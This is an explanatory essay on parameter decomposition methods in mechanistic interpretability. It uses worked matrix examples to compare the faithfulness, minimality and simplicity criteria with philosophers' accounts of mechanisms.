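# Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity as an operational definition of a neural network mechanism

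## What are network weights, and what do philosophers mean by a mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the procedure by which a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in this field that split a network's weights, the numbers set by training, into components that add up to the original weights. The methods' inventors propose to call these components the network's mechanisms if they meet a short list of requirements. "Mechanism" already has a worked-out meaning in the philosophy of science. Since the 1990s, a group of authors known as the new mechanists has analysed what biologists look for when they seek the mechanism of, say, protein synthesis. The two uses of the word have largely separate histories. It is an open question whether the interpretability researchers' criterion captures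 the philosophers' notion, captures part of it, or gives the word a new meaning.

### Weights and the parameter vector

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, so that every number in the result is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, and then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function that treats each number on its own. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With two matrices, and $\sigma$ for the nonlinearity, the network is

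$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x).$$

Take $\sigma$ away and the two matrices collapse into one, their product, and the second layer has added nothing.

The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and each position in a list of activations is a neuron. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights are the same for every input, while the activations differ from input to input. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also have attention layers, whose separate heads use weight matrices to carry information from one position in the text to another.

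A network's parameter vector lists every entry of every matrix in one long row. It is a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. The small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has about 67 million weights. The trained network under study is called the target network, and anyone with the file can read each of its weights exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science for this reason, since its practitioners know everything about the lowest level of the system and very little about why the system behaves as it does. Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that one could write out a language model as a single composite function and still have no explanation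 of what it does in any particular case.

The network still has to be divided into parts. The most popular approach so far, sparse dictionary learning, divides up the activations by looking for directions that are rarely active and have a recognizable meaning when they are. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide up the weights instead. Gradient descent stores whatever the network learns in its parameter vector, so they expect a mechanism to be a vector with the same number of entries. Mechanisms should lie somewhere between the target network's own vector, which does everything the network does, and the vector of all zeros, which does nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also object that activation-based methods imitate the network with functions of a different form, which makes it hard to connect the resulting account to the weights that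 do the computing.

### One direction in, another out

The smallest useful example of a weight matrix has two numbers going in and two coming out. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

the product of a column $u = (2, 1)$ and a row $v = (1, -1)$. Multiplying an input $x$ by $A$ comes down to computing one number, the inner product $v \cdot x$, and returning that many copies of $u$. For $x = (3, 1)$ the inner product is $3 - 1 = 2$ and the output is $(4, 2)$. For $x = (5, 5)$ it is zero and nothing comes out. Whatever the input, the output lies along $(2, 1)$. Researchers therefore say that $A$ reads from the direction $v$ and writes to the direction $u$, an idiom on which *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) builds a whole decomposition method. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions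 it reads from and writes to, so $A$ has rank one.

Now add a second rank-one matrix $B$, which reads $(1, 1)$ and writes $(0, 1)$:

$$W = A + B = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the network receives only two kinds of input, multiples of $(1, 1)$ and multiples of $(1, -1)$. On $(5, 5)$, the matrix $W$ gives $(0, 10)$, all of which comes from $B$. Ablating a component means removing it or scaling it down to see what changes. Here, deleting or halving $A$ leaves the output at $(0, 10)$. On $(1, -1)$, the whole output, $(4, 2)$, comes from $A$.

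There are other ways to cut up $W$. One could take it row by row:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row holds the weights that feed one neuron, so this split divides the matrix by neuron. Like $A$ and $B$, its two pieces have rank one and add up exactly to $W$. On $(1, -1)$, the first piece gives $(4, 0)$ and the second gives $(0, 2)$, so removing either would change the output. An investigator can ignore one piece on every input with the split into $A$ and $B$, but on only one of the two kinds of input with the split into neurons.

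The problem with neurons is much worse in real networks. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, attribute this to the network having fewer neurons than features. (A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image.) In superposition, a layer stores or computes more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting them overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can fit five features into it by spacing their directions 72 degrees apart. Whatever reads one of these directions then also picks up about 31 per cent of the signal on either neighbouring direction, because the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are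 active at once.

Because of superposition, researchers who decompose a network's parameters may split a matrix into more pieces than its rank. For example, a matrix that writes into a plane has rank at most two, but it may need five pieces if the plane contains five overlapping features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) allows more rank-one pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

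Attention heads and layers don't always correspond to single mechanisms either, since some computations run across several heads and some representations spread over more than one layer. Braun and colleagues grant that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate, but they object that it would be needlessly long and made of polysemantic pieces. They imagine a network that has learned that the sky is blue and stores this fact in weights scattered over many neurons in several layers. They think a single vector in parameter space still implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and ablating the vector has no effect on all other inputs. They present this as a contention about how networks are built.

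### The three requirements

A vector of weights qualifies as a mechanism, on this approach, by belonging to a set of parameter components with the right properties. Braun and colleagues give three, each in a sentence:

- **Faithfulness**: the components sum to the parameters of the target network. (Other authors call a circuit faithful if it merely reproduces a network's behaviour, so the name "parameter faithfulness" is safer.)
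- **Minimality**: the decomposition uses as few components as possible to reproduce the network's behaviour on its training data, counting the components that each single input needs.
- **Simplicity**: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means low rank and few layers.

The two decompositions of $W$ are equally faithful and, since all the pieces have rank one, equally simple. They differ in minimality, which can distinguish them only because some inputs don't use every weight. Bushnaq and colleagues mention two ordinary ways this happens. The weights may read from a direction orthogonal to the current activations, as $A$ does on $(5, 5)$, or they may feed a neuron that the ReLU has set to zero.

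Braun and colleagues published the first method of the family, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. They tested it on toy models small enough that they knew in advance what the mechanisms should be. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025. It replaced full-length components with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single matrices that take less compute, and tested them by ablating them at random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in April 2026, was the first to decompose a whole language model. It searches for the most damaging ablations instead of relying on random ones, and it added a fourth requirement, mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the unneeded components be removable in any combination. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced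 targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which recovers only the pieces that handle a chosen set of inputs. Lee Sharkey is an author of all four papers, so the criterion has so far developed largely within one group of researchers.

The claim attached to the criterion has shifted. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues thought it would be justified to call components with the three properties the network's underlying mechanisms. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues turn this into something like a stipulation, writing that if components have the properties, "we say that they comprise the network's mechanisms". The 2026 paper calls the same components "strong candidates" for the mechanisms, and concedes in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist in networks other than toys. It also disclaims any strong presupposition about what a mechanism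 is, assuming only that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms, or not all to the same extent, on every input. Philosophers of science have said more about what a mechanism is.

### What the new mechanists mean

For much of the twentieth century, the standard philosophical account held that to explain an event was to derive it from a law of nature and the circumstances. This account suited physics but fit biology poorly. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's 2005 paper *Explanation* gives the example of a rule that a cell in the last phase of respiration makes at most three molecules of ATP, which supplies its energy, for each molecule of oxygen it uses. Even if this rule is called a law, a biologist will still want to know why it holds, and the answer describes a sequence of reactions in which the ATP-forming step occurs three times. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched journal titles and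 found 302 containing both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none containing both "law" and "protein synthesis".

Their standard example is the heart, which also illustrates the other definitions. It has four chambers, which contract and relax, and four valves, which stop blood from flowing backwards. On each side, blood passes from an atrium through a valve into a ventricle, then through a second valve into an artery. The heart works only if the chambers contract in the right order and at the right times.

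The most cited definition, from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing ones. It includes activities as well as entities because Machamer and colleagues hold that things cause effects only through what they do. A list of the heart's chambers, valves and their properties, for example, leaves out the pumping, and penicillin gets rid of pneumonia only through its activity. For Bechtel and Abrahamsen, a mechanism is a structure that performs some function, which it can do because of the parts it has, the operations they carry out and the way they are organised. They add that the coordinated working of the whole is responsible for one or more phenomena.

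A third version, due to Stuart Glennan and Phyllis Illari, deliberately requires only entities, or parts, that act and interact, and an organisation that makes what they do "responsible for the phenomenon", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) presents it. According to Polger's review of Glennan's book *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, Glennan offers this "minimal mechanism" as the common ground of the recent accounts. The remaining differences are mostly in terminology, which Kaiser clarifies in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*.

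| Account | The parts | What the parts do | What the whole is responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machamer and colleagues | entities | activities | regular changes from start to finish |
| Bechtel and Abrahamsen | component parts | operations | a function, and through it one or more phenomena |
| Minimal mechanism | entities (or parts) | activities and interactions | a phenomenon |

Some of the differences, however, are substantial. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that describing mechanisms as running from start to finish makes them look like production lines, whereas a heart inside a body responds continuously to its surroundings. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because it draws attention to the part acted upon, as when an enzyme operates on a substrate. The minimal definition doesn't require regularity or function, so that it can include mechanisms that work only once and mechanisms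 that serve no purpose. It also drops some earlier authors' requirement that one be able to alter each part separately. The start-to-finish description causes few problems for neural networks, since a single pass through a network begins with an input and ends with an output. Deciding how much separability to require is harder, because the new mechanists disagree about it and decomposition depends on it.

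### A phenomenon, parts, activities, organisation

The definitions share four elements. The first is the phenomenon, because every mechanism is a mechanism *for* something. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a truism with consequences, the main one being that the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. A beating heart pumps blood, but it also makes a sound, mostly through its valves snapping shut, which a physician hears through the chest wall. The chest wall is part of the mechanism for what the physician hears, but not of the mechanism for pumping. We can't draw either boundary by inspecting the heart until we have chosen which phenomenon to explain. Deciding whether a given part is relevant to that phenomenon is a separate problem, known as constitutive relevance. The best-known proposal, mutual manipulability, counts a part as relevant if changing the part changes the behaviour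 of the whole and changing the whole's behaviour changes the part.

None of the three requirements on parameter components refers to a phenomenon smaller than the network's entire behaviour. Minimality comes closest, since it concerns what the network needs to produce its output on each input. But researchers work out what a component is for only afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which the network uses it. The new mechanists describe discovery in the opposite order, where researchers first identify a phenomenon and then look for the parts that produce it.

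Philosophers are generally permissive about what counts as a part. According to the Stanford entry, the components of a mechanism may be distributed and may cut across the intuitive boundaries of objects. On this view, a parameter component can be a part even if it is spread across a thousand neurons and several layers. Others are stricter. In 1996 Glennan held that it should be possible in principle to take a part out of its mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. Some philosophers, following the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon, want parts to be nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are stronger than interactions between parts.

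Activities distinguish a mechanism from a collection of parts. On this account, an inactive object is not a mechanism, and neither is a jigsaw puzzle, however well its pieces fit. A file of weights on a disk would fail for the same reason. The mechanists' notion can apply only to a running network, where weights act on activations and changing a weight changes the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* moves partway toward this notion by treating a mechanism as a rank-one matrix together with the rule for when that matrix takes part in the computation.

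Finally, organisation distinguishes mechanisms from aggregates, whose properties are simple sums of their parts' properties. Parameter faithfulness requires the components to sum to the network's weights, but this does not make the network an aggregate, because the nonlinearity keeps its behaviour from being the sum of the components' behaviours. For example, if a ReLU follows the matrices above and the input is $(0, 2)$, then $A$ alone gives $(-4, -2)$, which the ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$, and $B$ alone gives $(0, 2)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. These two results add up to $(0, 2)$, but the two matrices together give $(-4, 0)$ before the ReLU and $(0, 0)$ after it. The effect of $B$ therefore depends on whether $A$ is present. The mechanists call this kind of dependence organisation, and even a complete list of components does not by itself describe it.

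Several critics think this account is so permissive that the notion of a mechanism has become trivial. In response, the encyclopedia entry lists things the account excludes, among them bare correlations, mere sequences in time, mathematical proofs and the periodic table. The minimal definition therefore has some content, but it is still easy to satisfy. The same entry notes that the definition's terms can be made concrete in lax or demanding ways. If parameter components turn out to meet the definition, the significance of that result will depend largely on which readings of "part" and "responsible for" they satisfy.

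### Levels

The parts of a mechanism can be mechanisms themselves. The heart is part of the circulatory system, and it has muscle cells with their own mechanism for contracting. These cells contract after a sudden change of voltage across their membranes, which, as in neurons, starts with sodium rushing in through channels. Machamer and colleagues describe the neuron's version step by step. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative. A voltage change spreading along the membrane repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the channel protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore, and hairpin-shaped stretches of the protein fold into the opening, where their charges let sodium through in preference to other ions. The incoming sodium makes the inside of the cell positive, peaking near 50 millivolts. A complete description, they say, has no gaps between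 one stage and the next. If one writes a mechanism as A→B→C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is.

The channel's opening is thus a component of the cell's change of voltage, which in the heart is a component of contraction, which is a component of pumping. New mechanists call these levels. One thing is at a lower level than another if it is part of the larger thing and its activity contributes to what the larger thing does. Size is not itself a criterion. Levels in this sense are local, so no single hierarchy covers all of nature. Since contribution depends on the phenomenon, choosing a different phenomenon usually gives a different set of levels.

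Biologists stop breaking a mechanism down, or "bottom out", when they reach parts that their field treats as unproblematic. Molecular biologists in 1999 stopped at molecules and ions and seldom went on to quantum mechanics, and Machamer and colleagues expect such stopping points to change. In parameter decomposition, a numerical penalty that favours simplicity sets the stopping point, as a field's interests do in biology. The penalty pushes towards the smallest pieces that still play separate roles, and researchers then group the rank-one subcomponents back into larger components if they tend to act together.

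### The account applied to networks

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, made the case for applying this philosophy to AI. They argue that much work on explaining AI systems uses a divide-and-conquer strategy and fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. They propose using the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences to uncover the system's functional organisation. Millière and Buckner also treat interpretability as a search for mechanisms, and they emphasise intervention. Researchers alter parts of a network one at a time to learn what each contributes, much as a pharmacologist blocks a receptor or a geneticist knocks out a gene. Ablating a parameter component is one such intervention.

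*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether every network has one true decomposition, as interpretability researchers often write as if it does. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool of dictionary learning, yield more or fewer units depending on the experimenter's settings, an effect known as feature splitting. Researchers tend to count this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues suspect that the mistake is to expect a single correct set of units. If mechanisms are nested, no single level of description is the mechanistic one, and a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

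This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "ground truth mechanisms", which is used throughout the parameter decomposition papers. The phrase is harmless for toy models, because the researchers set the task and know what the parts should be. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that language models have no ground truth to compare against. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with Williams and colleagues, arguing that a network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, whether or not anyone has found it. Nesting settles only part of the dispute. A coarse decomposition and a fine one can both be correct, as an account of the heart's chambers and an account of its ion channels both are. But nesting does not show that two decompositions can both be correct when they address the same behaviour at the same level and divide the weights differently, as the two splits of $W$ do. Preferring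 $A$ and $B$ to the rows requires a further reason, which the requirements on parameter components are meant to supply.

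## What does it show that components add up to the original weights?

Parameter faithfulness ties a decomposition to one particular set of weights, so it rules out an account that matches the network's outputs but describes different weights. The requirement rules out few other bad accounts, so it is close to worthless on its own. It gives no reason to prefer $A$ and $B$ to the rows of $W$, because both pairs add up to $W$.

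### The condition, its loss and the remainder

Write $\theta^*$ for the target network's parameter vector and $P_1, \dots, P_C$ for the parameter components, all of them lists of $N$ numbers. Parameter faithfulness is the condition

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c.$$

Components are added entry by entry, so a component is not a subset of the weights. For example, the bottom-right weight of $W$ is 0, but that entry is $-1$ in $A$ and $+1$ in $B$. In *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) told Sharkey that he found this strange, because a mechanism could then be three times one weight minus twice another. Sharkey answered that researchers shouldn't assume which directions matter, and that if the neuron directions do matter more in a network, the method should reveal this.

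Training begins with random components, which add up to a random vector, and then reduces the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\theta^*_i - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{c,i}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose training recovers $A$ perfectly but gives $B$ a bottom-left entry of 0.9 instead of 1. The sum misses one of four weights by 0.1, and the loss is $0.01/4 = 0.0025$. APD and SPD both use this loss, so in both methods the equality holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper that the three properties can trade off. Researchers choose how much the loss for each property counts and minimise the total, which may leave the sum slightly wrong in exchange for fewer active components.

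VPD makes the sum exact by definition. For each weight matrix $W^l$, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) subtract the learned subcomponents, each a column $U_c^l$ times a row $(V_c^l)^\top$, and call whatever is left a component too:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top.$$

In the example above, the remainder $\Delta$ is a matrix with 0.1 in the bottom-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The subcomponents and $\Delta$ now add up to the original weights however badly training went, so an exact sum is no longer evidence that training succeeded. The evidence has to come from $\Delta$, which should not affect the network's output. Unlike a subcomponent, $\Delta$ may have any rank, so it could contain a complicated computation. VPD therefore sets the causal importance of $\Delta$ to zero on every input, which means that training penalises any change in the output when $\Delta$ is scaled down or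 removed. Training also penalises the average squared entry of $\Delta$ to keep it small. This penalty is the old faithfulness loss, but it is no longer needed to make the sum match the original weights.

The remainder in the finished decomposition is small, but it affects the model's predictions. Deleting it and keeping every subcomponent raises the language model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model had reached 2.72 after about 82 per cent of its training compute, so the deletion cancels an improvement that took the remaining 18 per cent. The sum also covers only about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights, because VPD decomposed the 24 matrices inside the model's layers and left out the matrices that turn words into activations and activations back into words.

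The targeted method, tPD, also has a leftover component, a high-rank catch-all that Vigouroux and Sharkey use to handle every input outside the chosen set. This catch-all does most of what the network does, whereas VPD's remainder should never matter.

### Why look among vectors of weights at all?

Braun and colleagues argue that parameter space meets four requirements for a space of mechanisms. Such a space should contain the candidates between the whole network and nothing, which are roughly vectors that are shorter than the target's and point partly in the same direction, as $A$ and $B$ do relative to $W$. It should also allow for mechanisms spread over many neurons, heads or layers, for superposition, and for mechanisms that work on several dimensions at once. As an example of the last, Sharkey told Filan that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle.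 Seven separate directions can describe these points, but a description that uses a single two-dimensional object is shorter and keeps the days in order.

These four points are good reasons to think that parameter space is large enough, but not that mechanisms *add up* in it. Neurons fail the second and third tests, and parameter space passes them. But all four points would still apply if mechanisms overlapped in parameter space or combined by some other rule. Local loss landscape decomposition searches the same space without the sum condition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it as also learning directions in parameter space that few inputs use, but reconstructing gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights. (A gradient records how a quantity would respond to a small change in each weight.) Sharkey told Filan that adding up is probably a fairly powerful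 way to decompose a network, but not necessarily the only one.

### The same behaviour from different weights

Interpretability researchers already had a notion of faithfulness before parameter decomposition. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the attention heads that the language model GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. They counted a circuit, a selected part of the network, as faithful if it performed the task about as well as the whole network. This is a condition on behaviour, and Braun and colleagues note that a condition on the weights is stricter. Components that add up to the target's weights must behave like the target when all of them are present, but components can also match the target's behaviour without adding up to its weights. For example, suppose the target is the two-layer network $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$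 is the ReLU. Doubling every entry of $W_1$ and halving every entry of $W_2$ leaves the output unchanged for every input, since the ReLU of twice a number is twice its ReLU. Components that add up to these new weights behave like the target but do not add up to its weights.

Anyone who wants to know how a network produces its answers should welcome a stricter condition, because a network that multiplies and a table of stored products may give identical answers by different mechanisms. Not every difference in weights is a difference in mechanism, though, since most people would say that the mechanism stays the same in the doubling example. This matters little when there is only one target network to explain. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only the complete sum. An explanation of how the network handles one input would cite perhaps five components rather than ten thousand,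 and the sum condition implies nothing about how those five behave on their own.

A transcoder is a substitute for one layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. It uses a large stock of units called latents, each of which adds a fixed direction to the output when it is active. It is usually much wider than the layer it replaces and often uses a different nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) argue that these differences let it compute things the original layer could not, and that it may reach the right output through a structure the original lacks. Any combination of parameter components, by contrast, is a set of weights that the original network could have had, which is why they describe the components as merely another set of coordinates. The boundary between the two approaches is in dispute, however. *Weights Read and Write Features* recasts transcoders as a special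 case of parameter decomposition, and its own method does not require components to add up to the original weights.

### Does the sum prevent feature splitting?

Requiring components to add up to the original weights is also supposed to prevent feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary yields more and finer units. Braun and colleagues consider a layer that applies a linear map in $d$ dimensions. A transcoder can imitate this layer with ever more specialised latents, each for a narrower class of inputs. Parameter components must add up to the map, so one cannot simply keep adding more of them, and Braun and colleagues expect APD to return a single $d$-dimensional component.

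Their argument is easy to check in the plane, with the five features spaced 72 degrees apart. Let the layer copy its input, so that its matrix is the identity $I$. For each feature direction $v_k$ (a column of length one), the natural rank-one piece is $v_kv_k^\top$, which reads that direction and writes it back unchanged. The five pieces add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} v_kv_k^\top = \tfrac{5}{2}\,I,$$

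two and a half times too much. A hundred evenly spaced directions would give $50\,I$. One can shrink each of the five pieces to two-fifths of its size, and then the sum is right. But now each piece returns only 40 per cent of its own feature, and an input along $v_1$ needs the others to make up the difference, which minimality penalises. So far the argument works.

But the sum condition alone does not prevent splitting. A decomposition can keep the five pieces at full size and add a sixth, $-\tfrac{3}{2}\,I$. The total is then exactly $I$, and an input along any one feature still needs only that feature's piece to produce the correct output. Another condition has to stop the decomposition from including an unused component to cancel the excess. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) therefore explain why VPD should not split features by appealing to the requirement that unneeded components be removable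 in any combination, not to the sum.

### Experts that know nothing about the target

Braun and colleagues had already seen the general form of this loophole in the APD paper. Take $C-1$ expert networks with the same architecture as the target, each good at one of the tasks that the target can do. They may come from anywhere, and their weights need have nothing to do with the target's. Then define one last component:

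$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1}P_c.$$

The components add up to $\theta^*$ exactly, and the decomposition is as minimal as it could be, because a single expert is enough to match the target's performance on each input. But we learn nothing from it about how the target works.

The matrix $W$ is big enough to show this in numbers. It sends $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(4,2)$, and an expert for either kind of input has to get only that kind right. Here are two that do, with the remainder that makes up the total:

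$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{E_1}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}}_{E_2}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-2&-2\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}}_{R}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}=W.$$

We can write down $E_1$ and $E_2$ from $W$'s outputs on the two kinds of input, without knowing any of its four entries. Both have rank one. $E_1$ alone gives the correct output $(0,2)$ on $(1,1)$, and $E_2$ alone gives the correct output $(4,2)$ on $(1,-1)$. Judged by the number of components needed per input, this decomposition is as good as $A$ and $B$.

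On $(1,1)$, $E_2$ gives $(4,2)$ and $R$ gives $(-4,-2)$. Each would change the output considerably on its own, and they look idle only because they cancel. Under the other decomposition, $A$ gives $(0,0)$ on this input, so there is nothing to cancel. Removing $R$ but keeping $E_2$ reveals the cancellation, because the output changes by $(4,2)$. This is why both papers require that unused components be removable partly and in any combination.

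Without some such requirement, the freedom is enormous. One can choose $C-1$ components however one likes, all $N$ numbers in each, and the last will always balance the books. Restricting the pieces to rank one helps less than one might hope. If $U$ holds the columns of all the subcomponents of a matrix and $V^\top$ their rows, then

$$W = UV^\top = (UM)(M^{-1}V^\top)$$

for every invertible matrix $M$, and nearly every choice of $M$ gives a different set of rank-one pieces with the same sum. Simplicity doesn't close the gap either. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe a decomposition with one made-up low-rank component for each training input, chosen to give the right output on that input alone. One more component brings the total to $\theta^*$, and the rest amount to a lookup table of the training data.

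### Do mechanisms add?

Even if a network consists of distinct mechanisms, a method that looks for components that sum to the original weights will find those mechanisms only if they add together, at least approximately, in weight space and if the unused ones can be removed without changing the output. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity. They treat whether ordinary networks satisfy it as an empirical question.

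Their theoretical support comes from work on circuits in superposition, including a 2024 construction by Bushnaq and Jake Mendel for packing many small networks into a larger one. The construction adds the weights of the small circuits together, so the circuits share neurons and the larger network computes more functions than it has neurons. Unused circuits still add some noise to the shared neurons, but the nonlinearities filter out most of it as long as few circuits are active at once. Removing the unused circuits therefore changes the output only by about as much as the noise already present. This shows that a network can store its mechanisms additively and in superposition, but not that gradient descent builds networks this way. Braun and colleagues also tested the assumption in one of their trained toy models by removing random combinations of inactive components, and the output changed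 little.

Stefan Heimersheim, a joint first author of the APD paper, has since expressed doubts. He thinks that the toy model in question probably does not compute in superposition after all, and he knows of no trained network that clearly works like the constructions. The other toy examples are ones in which each weight belongs to exactly one component, and there addition is trivial. He also separates two ideas that the assumption runs together. Suppose a network has mechanisms $a$, $b$ and $c$. If they are removable, then for every selection of them there is some set of weights that implements just that selection: $\theta_{ab}$ for the first two, $\theta_c$ for the third alone, and so on. Linearity demands in addition that

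$$\theta_{abc} = \theta_{ab}+\theta_c = \theta_a+\theta_b+\theta_c.$$

Removability doesn't guarantee this. Heimersheim suspects that it often fails, because a ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. Removing those other inputs shifts the neuron's effective threshold.

Two functions of a network can be separately removable even if the weights that implement each one don't add up to the original weights. For example, suppose a neuron computes $\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never active together. It computes how far $x_1$ exceeds 1 and how far $x_2$ does. We can write its two weights and constant as $(1,1,-1)$. Removing the second function leaves $(1,0,-1)$, and removing the first leaves $(0,1,-1)$, so either can be removed without affecting the other. But these two neurons add up to $(1,1,-2)$, which has the wrong threshold because both functions need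 the constant and the sum counts it twice.

One can defend linearity by making the constant a component of its own. Then $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,-1)$ add up correctly, and each job uses two of the three. (APD and SPD treat all such constants, called biases, as one component that is always active.) But none of the three components does either job by itself. The components that add up are therefore shared parts, and the mechanism for each job is a combination of them.

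### Aggregates and organised wholes

None of the new mechanists' definitions requires the parts of a mechanism to sum to anything. The closest requirement is Machamer and colleagues' demand that a complete description leave no gaps between stages, but this applies only to the stages of one mechanism. An account of how the heart pumps may ignore tissue that contributes nothing to pumping. The sum condition covers the whole system. When Filan applied the idea to a car, he took it to mean that the pieces put together give back the whole car. Mechanisms in the philosophers' sense would often fail this condition because the same part can belong to more than one mechanism, as with the neuron that has two jobs. The heart's valves belong to both the mechanism for pumping and the mechanism for the sound that a physician hears, so adding the two mechanisms would count the valves twice.

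Philosophers have a developed account of when a whole is the sum of its parts, which they use mainly as a contrast to organisation. Wimsatt's *Aggregativity* (2022, first published in 1997) gives four conditions for a property of a system to be aggregative. Roughly, the property must stay the same when one rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones, change only in amount when one adds or removes parts, and stay the same when one takes the system apart and regroups it. The parts must also not help or hinder one another. Mass meets all four conditions. Most properties that interest biologists fail at least one, and Wimsatt calls such properties emergent, meaning only that they depend on how the parts are organised. He thinks they can still be explained through the parts. *Time is of the Essence* (2013) goes further and treats the difference between organised wholes and simple aggregates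 as central to distinguishing levels of analysis.

A network's parameter vector is aggregative in Wimsatt's sense, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter, because the components add up to the same total in any order and any grouping. The earlier ReLU example showed that the network's behaviour is not aggregative. So the sum condition concerns the one property of the network that organisation doesn't affect, while the behaviour that a mechanism is supposed to explain depends on organisation throughout.

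Wimsatt also observes that a system may meet his conditions under one decomposition and fail them under another. In such cases, the conditions can help an investigator choose a decomposition. They can't help with mass, which adds up under every decomposition. Whether a surgeon separates a heart into chambers and valves or cuts it into even slices, the masses of the pieces add up to the mass of the heart. Likewise, a network's weight matrix $W$ is the sum of $A$ and $B$, of its rows, or of two experts and a remainder. These decompositions differ in how the output changes when some pieces are missing.

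## How is it decided which components an input uses?

Many different sets of components add up to the same weights, so the choice between them depends mainly on minimality. Minimality requires counting the components an input uses, and all these methods test for use by removal. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) call a subcomponent necessary on an input if one cannot ablate it without affecting the output. A direct check would run the network once for every combination of components one might remove. Thirty components have about a billion combinations, so APD and SPD both estimate the answer, in different ways.

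### Two ways to cut the identity matrix

Take a layer that copies two numbers. Its matrix is the identity, and here are two ways to write it as a sum of rank-one pieces, one straight and one tilted:

$$I=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{S_1}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{S_2}
=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}.5&.5\\.5&.5\end{pmatrix}}_{T_1}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}.5&-.5\\-.5&.5\end{pmatrix}}_{T_2}.$$

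$S_1$ reads the first number and $S_2$ the second. $T_1$ reads their sum and $T_2$ their difference.

| Input | $S_1$ gives | $S_2$ gives | Straight pieces needed | $T_1$ gives | $T_2$ gives | Tilted pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | $(3,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | 1 | $(1.5,1.5)$ | $(1.5,-1.5)$ | 2 |
| $(3,3)$ | $(3,0)$ | $(0,3)$ | 2 | $(3,3)$ | $(0,0)$ | 1 |

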